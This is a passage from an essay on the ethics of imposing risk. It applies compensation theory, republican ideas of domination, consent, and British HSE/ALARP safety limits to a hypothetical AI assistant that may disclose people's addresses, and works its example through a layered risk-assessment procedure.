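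McCarthy compares two rules for compensation. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes a risk pays everyone who bears it. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they pay only those who suffer the harm, and pay them in full. If the company is certain to keep its promise to pay, both rules are worth the same to each person beforehand. For the assistant, the company would pay 100 million people 0.001 units each under the first rule, or about 100 people 1,000 units each under the second.

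McCarthy prefers the Natural Lottery Rule because it is much easier to follow. The company makes 100 payments a year instead of 100 million, and it only has to find out whom it harmed. It doesn't need to know the probability of harm. If its estimate is thirty times too low, it will make thirty times as many payments as it expected.

Critics compare this rule to offering to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. On McCarthy's view, the exposure itself infringes a right, so the company infringes the rights of 100 million people but pays only 100 of them. If it must also compensate everyone else, it is back to paying people directly for exposure. By the same rule, a driver would owe money to every pedestrian she passes, which revives the paralysis problem. McCarthy can reply that a guarantee, like insurance, is worth having even if you never claim on it. But a guarantee that people didn't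 ask for, from a company they have never dealt with, is worth only as much as the company's willingness and ability to pay.

*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* rejects the popular thesis that people who infringe a right owe compensation, partly because of cases in which the infringer is blameless.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Endörfer argues that the choice between the two kinds of payment counts against the ex ante view, which judges complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known. In a case Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from an aeroplane. A falling part severs his left arm.

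Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that amount to anyone the debris hits, or give everyone under the flight paths $0.50 in advance and nothing afterwards. Both are worth $0.50 to each person beforehand, so the first is no better on the ex ante view. If the advance payment rose to $1, it would be the better option on that view. Endörfer's callousness objection is that it would then be acceptable to tell Jeb, as he lies injured in his field, that he has already had his dollar.

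Defenders of the ex ante view have several replies:

- *Others have a duty to help Jeb anyway.* Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, the view is still callous. If it is worth as much as $500,000, the ex post view could also permit flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.
- *People fear being left without compensation.* A slightly larger advance payment would make up for such a small fear.
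- *People are risk-averse and would rather be insured.* A large enough certain payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade them. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, which is 20,000 times the cost of compensating the ten whom debris is likely to hit. But Endörfer points out that contractualists can't object to a total, only to what each contributor has to pay.
- *The airlines could pay both amounts.* Beforehand, $0.50 plus the promise is worth exactly $1, so a plain payment of $1 is just as good.

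Another reply uses Frick's decomposition test, which requires evaluating each act at the time someone performs it. Refusing to help Jeb after the accident is a new act. At that point he needs $500,000 and the cost to each passenger would be tiny, so the refusal is hard to justify. This seems to answer the charge of callousness, but it leads to the first horn of Endörfer's dilemma, since the ex post view would also permit the activity wherever money can repair the harm.

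Endörfer welcomes that result. The ex post view seemed to forbid air travel because someone like Jeb would always have the strongest complaint. Once Jeb is fully compensated, the passengers' complaint against a ban is stronger than his.

This reasoning does much less to justify the assistant's risk. A user who goes without the assistant loses only 0.01 units, so a woman whose address it reveals must be left with a loss no greater than that after compensation. Her compensation would have to repair 99.999 per cent of a harm of 1,000 units. Compensation has to repair more of the harm when the activity is worth less to each person.

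### What can money repair?

Money can pay for new locks, a move, or a lost deposit, but it can't make a stranger forget an address. Likewise, the 400 euros awarded in *Bindl* didn't undo the transfer of the man's data. If a disclosure helps a man find and kill his former wife, nobody can compensate her.

Endörfer accepts that the ex post view becomes strict again when harms can't be repaired. Ambulances may still speed if speeding is likely to kill one person and save two, because the harms on both sides are comparable. But if falling debris killed people, and nobody lost anything comparable without air travel, flying would be impermissible on this view. Endörfer suggests that perhaps airlines shouldn't route planes over people's homes. A company that took this view seriously would have to keep the assistant away from the addresses of people in danger, however much compensation it was willing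 to pay.

Compensation after the event also requires someone to know who was harmed and by whom. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen fall ill, but ten would have anyway, and no one can tell which five the chemical harmed. Similarly, a woman who finds a stranger outside her door may never learn whether he got her address from the assistant, a data broker or a neighbour. If only 40 of the 100 people can trace the disclosure to the company, the other 60 get nothing, and the promise of compensation is worth 0.0004 units to each person instead of 0.001.

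Imposing a risk may be wrong even if any resulting harm is fully repaired. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a six-chamber revolver loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for the damage. The rule is unacceptable even if surgeons can fully repair the injuries, because people can object to the conduct itself as well as to its results. If such objections didn't count, compensation would become what the philosopher Peter Railton calls "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

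If a fee of this kind costs a company $500,000 per disclosure, a safeguard that prevents 40 disclosures a year is worth up to $20 million a year to the company. If the safeguard costs $21 million a year, the company saves money by letting the assistant reveal the addresses. Compensation alone therefore leads to Keating's cost-justified standard, the weakest of the three. It works as a remedy for people whose rights the company infringes despite taking proper care, but it doesn't settle what proper care requires.

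### Risks that nobody can check

In 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked the family if they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm think neither the probability of an accident nor the lack of compensation fully explains what was wrong, because the residents' safety also depended on a company they couldn't control.

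Republican political philosophers call this domination. Their standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master may never interfere, but he could at any time, and the man is free only as long as the master's mood lasts. Maheshwari and Nyholm find three features of domination in some risk impositions:

- *A difference in power.* The company can put residents at risk, and they can't do the same to it. (This feature isn't strictly necessary, since two drunk drivers can dominate each other.)
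- *Dependency.* People can't escape the risk without a high cost, such as moving house or quitting a job.
- *Arbitrariness.* The people at risk have no control over how the company uses its power, so it can act as it pleases and with impunity.

On this account, two companies whose assistants carry the same one-in-a-million risk can treat people very differently. Suppose one company can change its safeguards overnight without telling anybody. The other needs independent approval for any change that raises the risk, and non-users can demand that it remove their details and appeal if it refuses. In both cases, the expected harm and the cost of full compensation are 100,000 units, but only the first company has unchecked power over 20 million strangers, and sending them money wouldn't change that. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add to Hansson's condition that the exposure must not involve domination.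 They suggest giving people a part in decisions about the risks they bear, and a way to contest those decisions.

One objection is that someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at risk without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against imposing a risk, but that the benefits of an ordinary activity can outweigh it. This is sensible, but it brings back the weighing that a right was supposed to limit. The account also doesn't say how much risk is too much. For example, a company under perfect democratic control could still reveal 10,000 addresses a year.

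### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk?

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Ethical risk for AI*. For each risk, they ask who makes the decisions, who benefits and who is exposed. When different people have these roles, some of them depend on others. Applied to the assistant, the roles look like this:

| | Decides about the risk | Benefits | Bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
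| The company | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user | Only whether to sign up | Yes | Yes |
| A non-user | No | No | Yes |
| A regulator | Yes | No | No |

In their terms, the company's relationship with its users is paternalistic, because the company decides about a risk that users both bear and benefit from. Its relationship with non-users is a negative externality, because the company decides and benefits while non-users bear the risk, which encourages carelessness. Users impose a smaller externality of the same kind on friends whose addresses they share for convenience.

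In Douglas and colleagues' robotaxi example, passengers depend on the developer, but it doesn't dominate them, because they chose the ride and it is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers didn't choose to share the road with the cars, and beyond traffic law they have little control over how the developer runs the cars. Users and non-users of the assistant differ in the same way, though a user who never understood the terms is less like a passenger than the company might claim.

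They argue that developers' responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination. Developers are obliged to reduce risks and account for their decisions, and they deserve blame if they don't. But a moral obligation doesn't limit anyone's power unless someone can enforce it, and even a kind master has obligations to the man he enslaves. Non-users are protected only if a regulator or court can act when the company fails in its duties. This matters because the regulator is the only decision-maker in the table that doesn't profit from the risk.

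### Asking eight billion people

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers consent to a risk that nobody can avoid. In his example, a taxi driver annoyed at a rising drawbridge asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Häggström believes that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and notes that Altman had asked few if any of the eight billion people at risk.

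The probability of such a catastrophe is disputed, and Häggström says there are no reliable estimates for the release of a new model. But even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Compensation would not help, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Requiring consent raises Hansson's problem for the entire world population, because giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, and any weaker requirement would expose some people who never agreed.

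Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met. Even if both were, one country's voters can't consent for the rest of the world. Nor can a majority consent for the minority, just as two of the taxi driver's three passengers can't consent to the jump for the third. A vote would still be worth having because it would put some check on the companies' power.

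The scope of consent is also a problem here. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of what AI might achieve. Häggström warns against applying that figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them, so voters who accepted the risk of one release would not thereby have accepted the risk of the series.

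## How could a risk assessment be built to respect rights?

Safety regulators have long had to decide how much risk companies may impose on people who never agreed to it. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks to workers and the public from work activities. HSE weighs costs against risks but also sets limits on risk that benefits can't normally override, so its method is a useful starting point for assessing risks to rights.

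### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must generally reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer compares the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

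ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a company may have to adopt a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE has no formula for how much more, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports rules of thumb from nuclear regulation. Under these, a company may have to adopt a precaution that costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice its benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE adds that a company can't rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone or use one to justify falling below existing good practice.

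The assistant's two safeguards show the difference. The filter halves the 100 disclosures, and the other safeguard prevents 40 of the remaining 50.

| Safeguard | Cost divided by harm prevented | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP, factor of 2 | ALARP, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter costing 30,000 units | 0.6 | Required | Required | Required |
| Filter costing 60,000 units | 1.2 | Not required | Required | Required |
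| Other safeguard, costing 200,000 units | 5 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The last row also depends on the severity of a disclosure. At 3,000 units instead of 1,000, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and even the lower factor requires the safeguard.

### Limits on individual and societal risk

ALARP determines when a company may stop adding precautions, but a risk can still be very high at that point. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore adds an upper limit, based on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below the limit, people may have to tolerate the risk if it is ALARP. If a risk is low enough to be "broadly acceptable", HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions, although companies must still take any that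 are reasonably practicable.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Below 1 in a million for anyone | Broadly acceptable |
| Above 1 in 5,000 for one accident that kills 50 or more people | Unacceptable |

The first three rows concern risk to an individual, and the last concerns societal risk, which includes how many people could die at once. HSE based the societal risk figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. All four figures are guidelines that HSE says people should apply with common sense. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but didn't intend to change this framework's principles.

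If these limits applied to privacy, the assistant's risk of one in a million would fall exactly on the edge of the broadly acceptable region. But HSE sometimes acts even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about one in 1.5 million. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk.

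### Why limits for deaths may not suit other rights

HSE applies these figures only to deaths and has cautioned that its limits for nuclear risks don't automatically apply to other industries. Applying the figures to rights is a bigger step than applying them to another industry.

Every death is extremely severe, whereas a disclosure can be anything from embarrassing to life-threatening. A limit on disclosures strict enough to protect the whereabouts of a woman in hiding would be far too strict for the details of a lunch appointment.

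HSE also justifies the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about one in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra one in a million raises that risk by a ten-thousandth. Disclosures have no comparable natural background. Almost all of them happen because somebody was careless or malicious, so if the existing rate were the benchmark, a new product would look more acceptable as companies leaked more addresses.

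HSE's example of an acceptable risk is electricity, which has a yearly risk of death of around one in a million but saves many more lives than it takes. The assistant's disclosures have no such offsetting benefit, because the assistant does nothing to protect a non-user's privacy.

A limit on each person's risk suits equal treatment even less well, because it doesn't restrict the difference between groups. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one in 20,000 male applicants and one in 11,000 female applicants. The tool would satisfy a limit of one in 10,000, although it wrongly rejects women at almost twice the rate. And if the tool slightly lowers every woman's score, the infringement is practically certain for each of them, so there is no small probability to compare with a limit.

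The societal limit has a different gap. It covers only single events, so it wouldn't count 100 disclosures on 100 separate errands. It would cover a database leak that exposed everyone's messages at once, but that leak would affect 100 million people, far more than the limit's 50. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of people affected, it would be one in ten billion a year, and the database's one-in-a-million annual chance of leaking would be 10,000 times too high.

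HSE's structure is easier to apply to rights than its numbers. An assessment of rights can also have an upper limit on risk, a duty to keep reducing risks that fall under that limit, and a lower level at which regulators turn to other problems.

### How much residual risk is acceptable under Article 9?

The EU AI Act already has part of this structure, since the residual risk of a high-risk system must be acceptable. The Commission's first draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this requirement was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard.

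Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the same phrase as equivalent to ALARP, and the revised standard left no room for economic considerations. The industry group for device certifiers then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, and those who did so kept weighing costs where regulators were less likely to see it.

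Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, in which someone must "reasonably" judge the risk acceptable. Negligence law offers a model for this judgment. Courts consider how likely and severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much the precaution would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless.

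The danger is that a company with a financial interest in the answer will decide what is reasonable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would therefore give risk more weight than cost, and suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise. They also want regulators and affected people to help decide what is acceptable, because the bodies that write technical standards have little experience of human rights. Industry practice can also change for commercial reasons. Google, for example, announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

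The final Act uses the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" for design measures but leaves out "reasonably". In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann still interprets this as ALARP, so that providers may stop when further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. This is a sensible way to apply the Act, but the phrase mentions feasibility, not cost. A stricter regulator could demand that the city council's version of the assistant include the 200,000-unit safeguard simply because engineers know how to build it.

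Teichmann acknowledges that deciding how much bias or intrusion is acceptable takes political and ethical judgement. The EU Charter and court decisions can guide that judgement. But even a perfect ALARP test wouldn't establish that a system is good enough to use, because a provider could install every reasonably practicable safeguard and still expose each non-user to a one-in-a-thousand risk.

### A layered procedure

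The procedure in the table below combines safety regulation with legal and philosophical views. No law or author prescribes it, and no single view supports all of it. An option must pass the first six steps before its total benefits count in its favour.

| Step | A view that supports it | A view that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exclude prohibited acts | Nozick: rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal | Kaplow and Shavell: such rules can forbid something that would benefit everyone |
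| 2. Rate severity before probability | Gasiola, Cen and Zufall: the AI Act partly works this way | McCarthy: the burden of a risk is its expected harm |
| 3. Report the risk per person, the expected number of infringements and the chance of any | Thoma: a designer chooses for every copy at once | Frick: a complaint depends on one person's prospects, not on totals |
| 4. Identify who bears risk without benefit | Hansson: exposure must be part of a fair exchange | Lazar: many users' gains can outweigh small risks to non-users |
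| 5. Look for a less infringing design | Keating: companies should take all feasible precautions against significant risks | Masur and Posner: feasibility rules can waste resources |
| 6. Secure notice and remedy | Thomson: people who justifiably infringe a right still owe something | *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*: infringing a right doesn't in itself create a duty to compensate |
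| 7. Compare expected harm and benefit among the remaining options | McCarthy: expected consequences determine what is permissible | Tenenbaum: multiplying a duty by a probability is a mistake |

### The assistant, step by step

The launch is not a prohibited act, because the EU doesn't ban assistants that run errands and nobody at the company decides to reveal a particular person's address. But releasing an update that engineers knew would reveal a particular woman's address would be prohibited, and the company would have to drop the update however many users it helped.

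Assessors then consider how bad a disclosure would be, regardless of how likely it is. Revealing a home address to the wrong person can put someone in danger, so the assistant has to go through the remaining steps. If the worst it could do were to show a colleague a lunch appointment, the company could go straight to comparing expected harm and benefit.

The company reports a yearly risk of one in a million per person, 100 expected disclosures, and a practical certainty of at least one. It also has to report how high the risk could plausibly be given its data, because HSE says regulators shouldn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. These figures let a regulator distinguish the assistant from the version with a single database, but they don't rule out the launch.

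The 20 million non-users bear risk without benefit, so the procedure protects them with a comparison borrowed from Frick. The launch fails if any non-user's expected loss exceeds the 0.009 units that a user would lose without the assistant. The average non-user's loss is small enough, but the women hiding from violent men have an expected loss of 0.1 units each, so the launch fails. If there are 200 of these women, they add only about 20 units to a total expected harm of 100,000, so an assessor who looked only at the total would probably miss them.

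The company doesn't know who these women are, and keeping a list of women in hiding would be dangerous, so it needs a design that protects every non-user. The filter and the 200,000-unit safeguard together would cut the risk by 90%, but each woman would still have an expected loss of 0.01 units, slightly more than any user's net gain.

Suppose the company instead combines the filter with a block that withholds a non-user's details unless that person has agreed to their use. The block makes the assistant less convenient, so each user loses 0.001 units a year, but it prevents disclosures about non-users, apart from rare faults that the figures ignore. Adding the 200,000-unit safeguard would now prevent 32 more disclosures, and those 200,000 units are 6.25 times the value of the harm prevented. The rule of thumb for low risks treats that ratio as grossly disproportionate, so the company may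 leave the safeguard out.

Before people sign up, the company gives them notice of the size of the risk and the evidence for it. This matters most to a user who is herself in hiding, because the block doesn't protect her. After a disclosure, the company promptly tells the person affected, helps limit the damage, and pays for what money can repair. An independent body hears complaints.

Only now does the company compare totals.

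| Option | Disclosures about users | Disclosures about non-users | Benefit | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Net benefit | Passes the earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 80 | 20 | 800,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 700,000 | No |
| Filter | 40 | 10 | 800,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 720,000 | No |
| Filter and 200,000-unit safeguard | 8 | 2 | 800,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 560,000 | No |
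| Filter and block | 40 | 0 | 720,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 650,000 | Yes |
| No launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The company may launch the assistant with the filter and the block. It should still expect to expose about 40 people a year, but all of them will be users who knew the risk and benefited from taking it. The procedure also rules out the earlier variation in which each non-user faces a risk of thirty in a million, although the original sum allowed it.

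### Can a company get round it by splitting things up?

The company couldn't help the original launch pass by dividing it among 1,000 subsidiaries, each serving 100,000 people. Each subsidiary would have only about a 10 per cent chance of any disclosure in a given year, which would look better in a report. But the procedure doesn't use that chance as a cut-off, and each person's risk would stay the same.

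Two HSE practices would help keep the reporting honest. For its societal limit, HSE assesses all the chemical units one company controls on one site as a single activity. A regulator could similarly assess everything a company runs on the same model together. HSE also expects a dangerous machine to have its guard in place however briefly anyone uses it, and a regulator could likewise require the filter on every errand.

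Splitting the risk among products is harder to prevent. If fifty companies each expose the average non-user to as much risk as the assistant does, every product passes the assessment for her, even though her total expected loss of 0.05 units would fail if one company imposed it. A regulator could cap each person's total expected loss, but would then have to decide how to divide that cap among competing companies, including those that haven't launched yet.

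A company can also cheat by combining safeguards. The filter alone costs 0.6 times the harm it prevents. If the company packages it with the 200,000-unit safeguard, the package costs 230,000 units and prevents 90,000 units of harm, a ratio of about 2.6. With a factor of two, the company could reject the whole package as grossly disproportionate and install neither safeguard. Assessors therefore have to test each safeguard separately as well as in combination.

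### Is it consistent?

The procedure can break the sure-thing principle, as Barrington's rounding rule does. Suppose a useful update will certainly expose one of the 100 million people, but the company doesn't know which. If it knew, releasing the update would be a prohibited act, whoever the person was. Because it doesn't know, each person's risk is one in 100 million and the update may pass, which gives the company a reason not to find out who would be exposed.

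A duty to run cheap tests would often solve this in practice, because engineers who know which record causes the fault can usually correct it. When they can't, the company has to give up an update that it could have released if it hadn't known which record was at fault. An assessor who finds this intolerable could also exclude acts that are certain to have a victim, even when no one knows who it will be. However, any large launch is practically certain to expose someone, so the assessor would need to explain why it matters whether the victim is already fixed or determined by chance. Steuwer tries to do this by distinguishing doomed people from unlucky ones.

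Whether a design is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. An assistant without a filter might be acceptable until someone invents the filter. This is consistent, because whether a company's conduct is justified depends partly on what it could have done instead. But a company that expects regulators to require every affordable safeguard has less reason to invent new ones, unless regulators also learn what its competitors can do.

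### What does the procedure cost?

If the company chose by net benefit alone, it would install the filter without the block and gain 720,000 units a year instead of 650,000. Protecting non-users therefore reduces the net benefit by 70,000 units, because users lose 80,000 units of convenience and ten fewer non-users suffer a disclosure, which is worth 10,000 units. Critics such as Masur and Posner could fairly call this a large sacrifice to prevent ten disclosures.

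If the block were impossible, for example because the assistant couldn't run any errand without mentioning other people, the company would lose much more. It would have to give up all 720,000 units because of the risk to 200 women, although it would probably never expose any of them. Someone who thinks that goes too far could relax the comparison for very small groups, but those groups are the least protected when decisions are based on totals.

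The procedure would still allow some services that put these women at risk. An email service worth 1 unit a year to each user could pass, because that benefit would exceed an expected loss of 0.1. This limits the protection, since a company can justify exposing non-users by making its product valuable enough to each user, though not merely by signing up more users.

### The case for plain expected harm

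Because the layered procedure has these complications, a regulator might prefer to add up expected harm and benefit. Two assessors with the same figures will reach the same answer. Dividing a launch into equal parts doesn't change the ratio of benefit to harm, and a free test can't make the expected result worse. If the regulator thinks the women in hiding deserve more protection, it can assign a higher severity to a disclosure about them.

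The layered procedure gives a company more to dispute, including which acts are prohibited, who counts as benefiting and when a cost is grossly disproportionate. A company with good lawyers may do better under seven loosely worded tests than under one formula. The history of medical devices is also a warning. If companies are going to weigh costs anyway, it is better for them to do it where regulators can check the arithmetic.

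This argument is strong on the formula but weaker on the figures that go into it. The company usually supplies the probability, which leaves room for risk hacking, and it has an interest in exaggerating the benefit. Suppose a year's use is worth 0.001 units to each user, but the company reports 0.01. The true benefit is 80,000 units, which is less than the expected harm, but the reported benefit is 800,000 units, so the original assistant passes by a factor of eight. Under the layered procedure, the same exaggeration wouldn't excuse the company from installing the filter, protecting the women in hiding or telling people about disclosures.

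A plain expected-harm calculation is hardest to manipulate when someone outside the company can measure both probability and severity. Banks' records of small refunds may make that possible, for example, but there are no comparable records of how much it harms a woman when a stranger learns where she lives.
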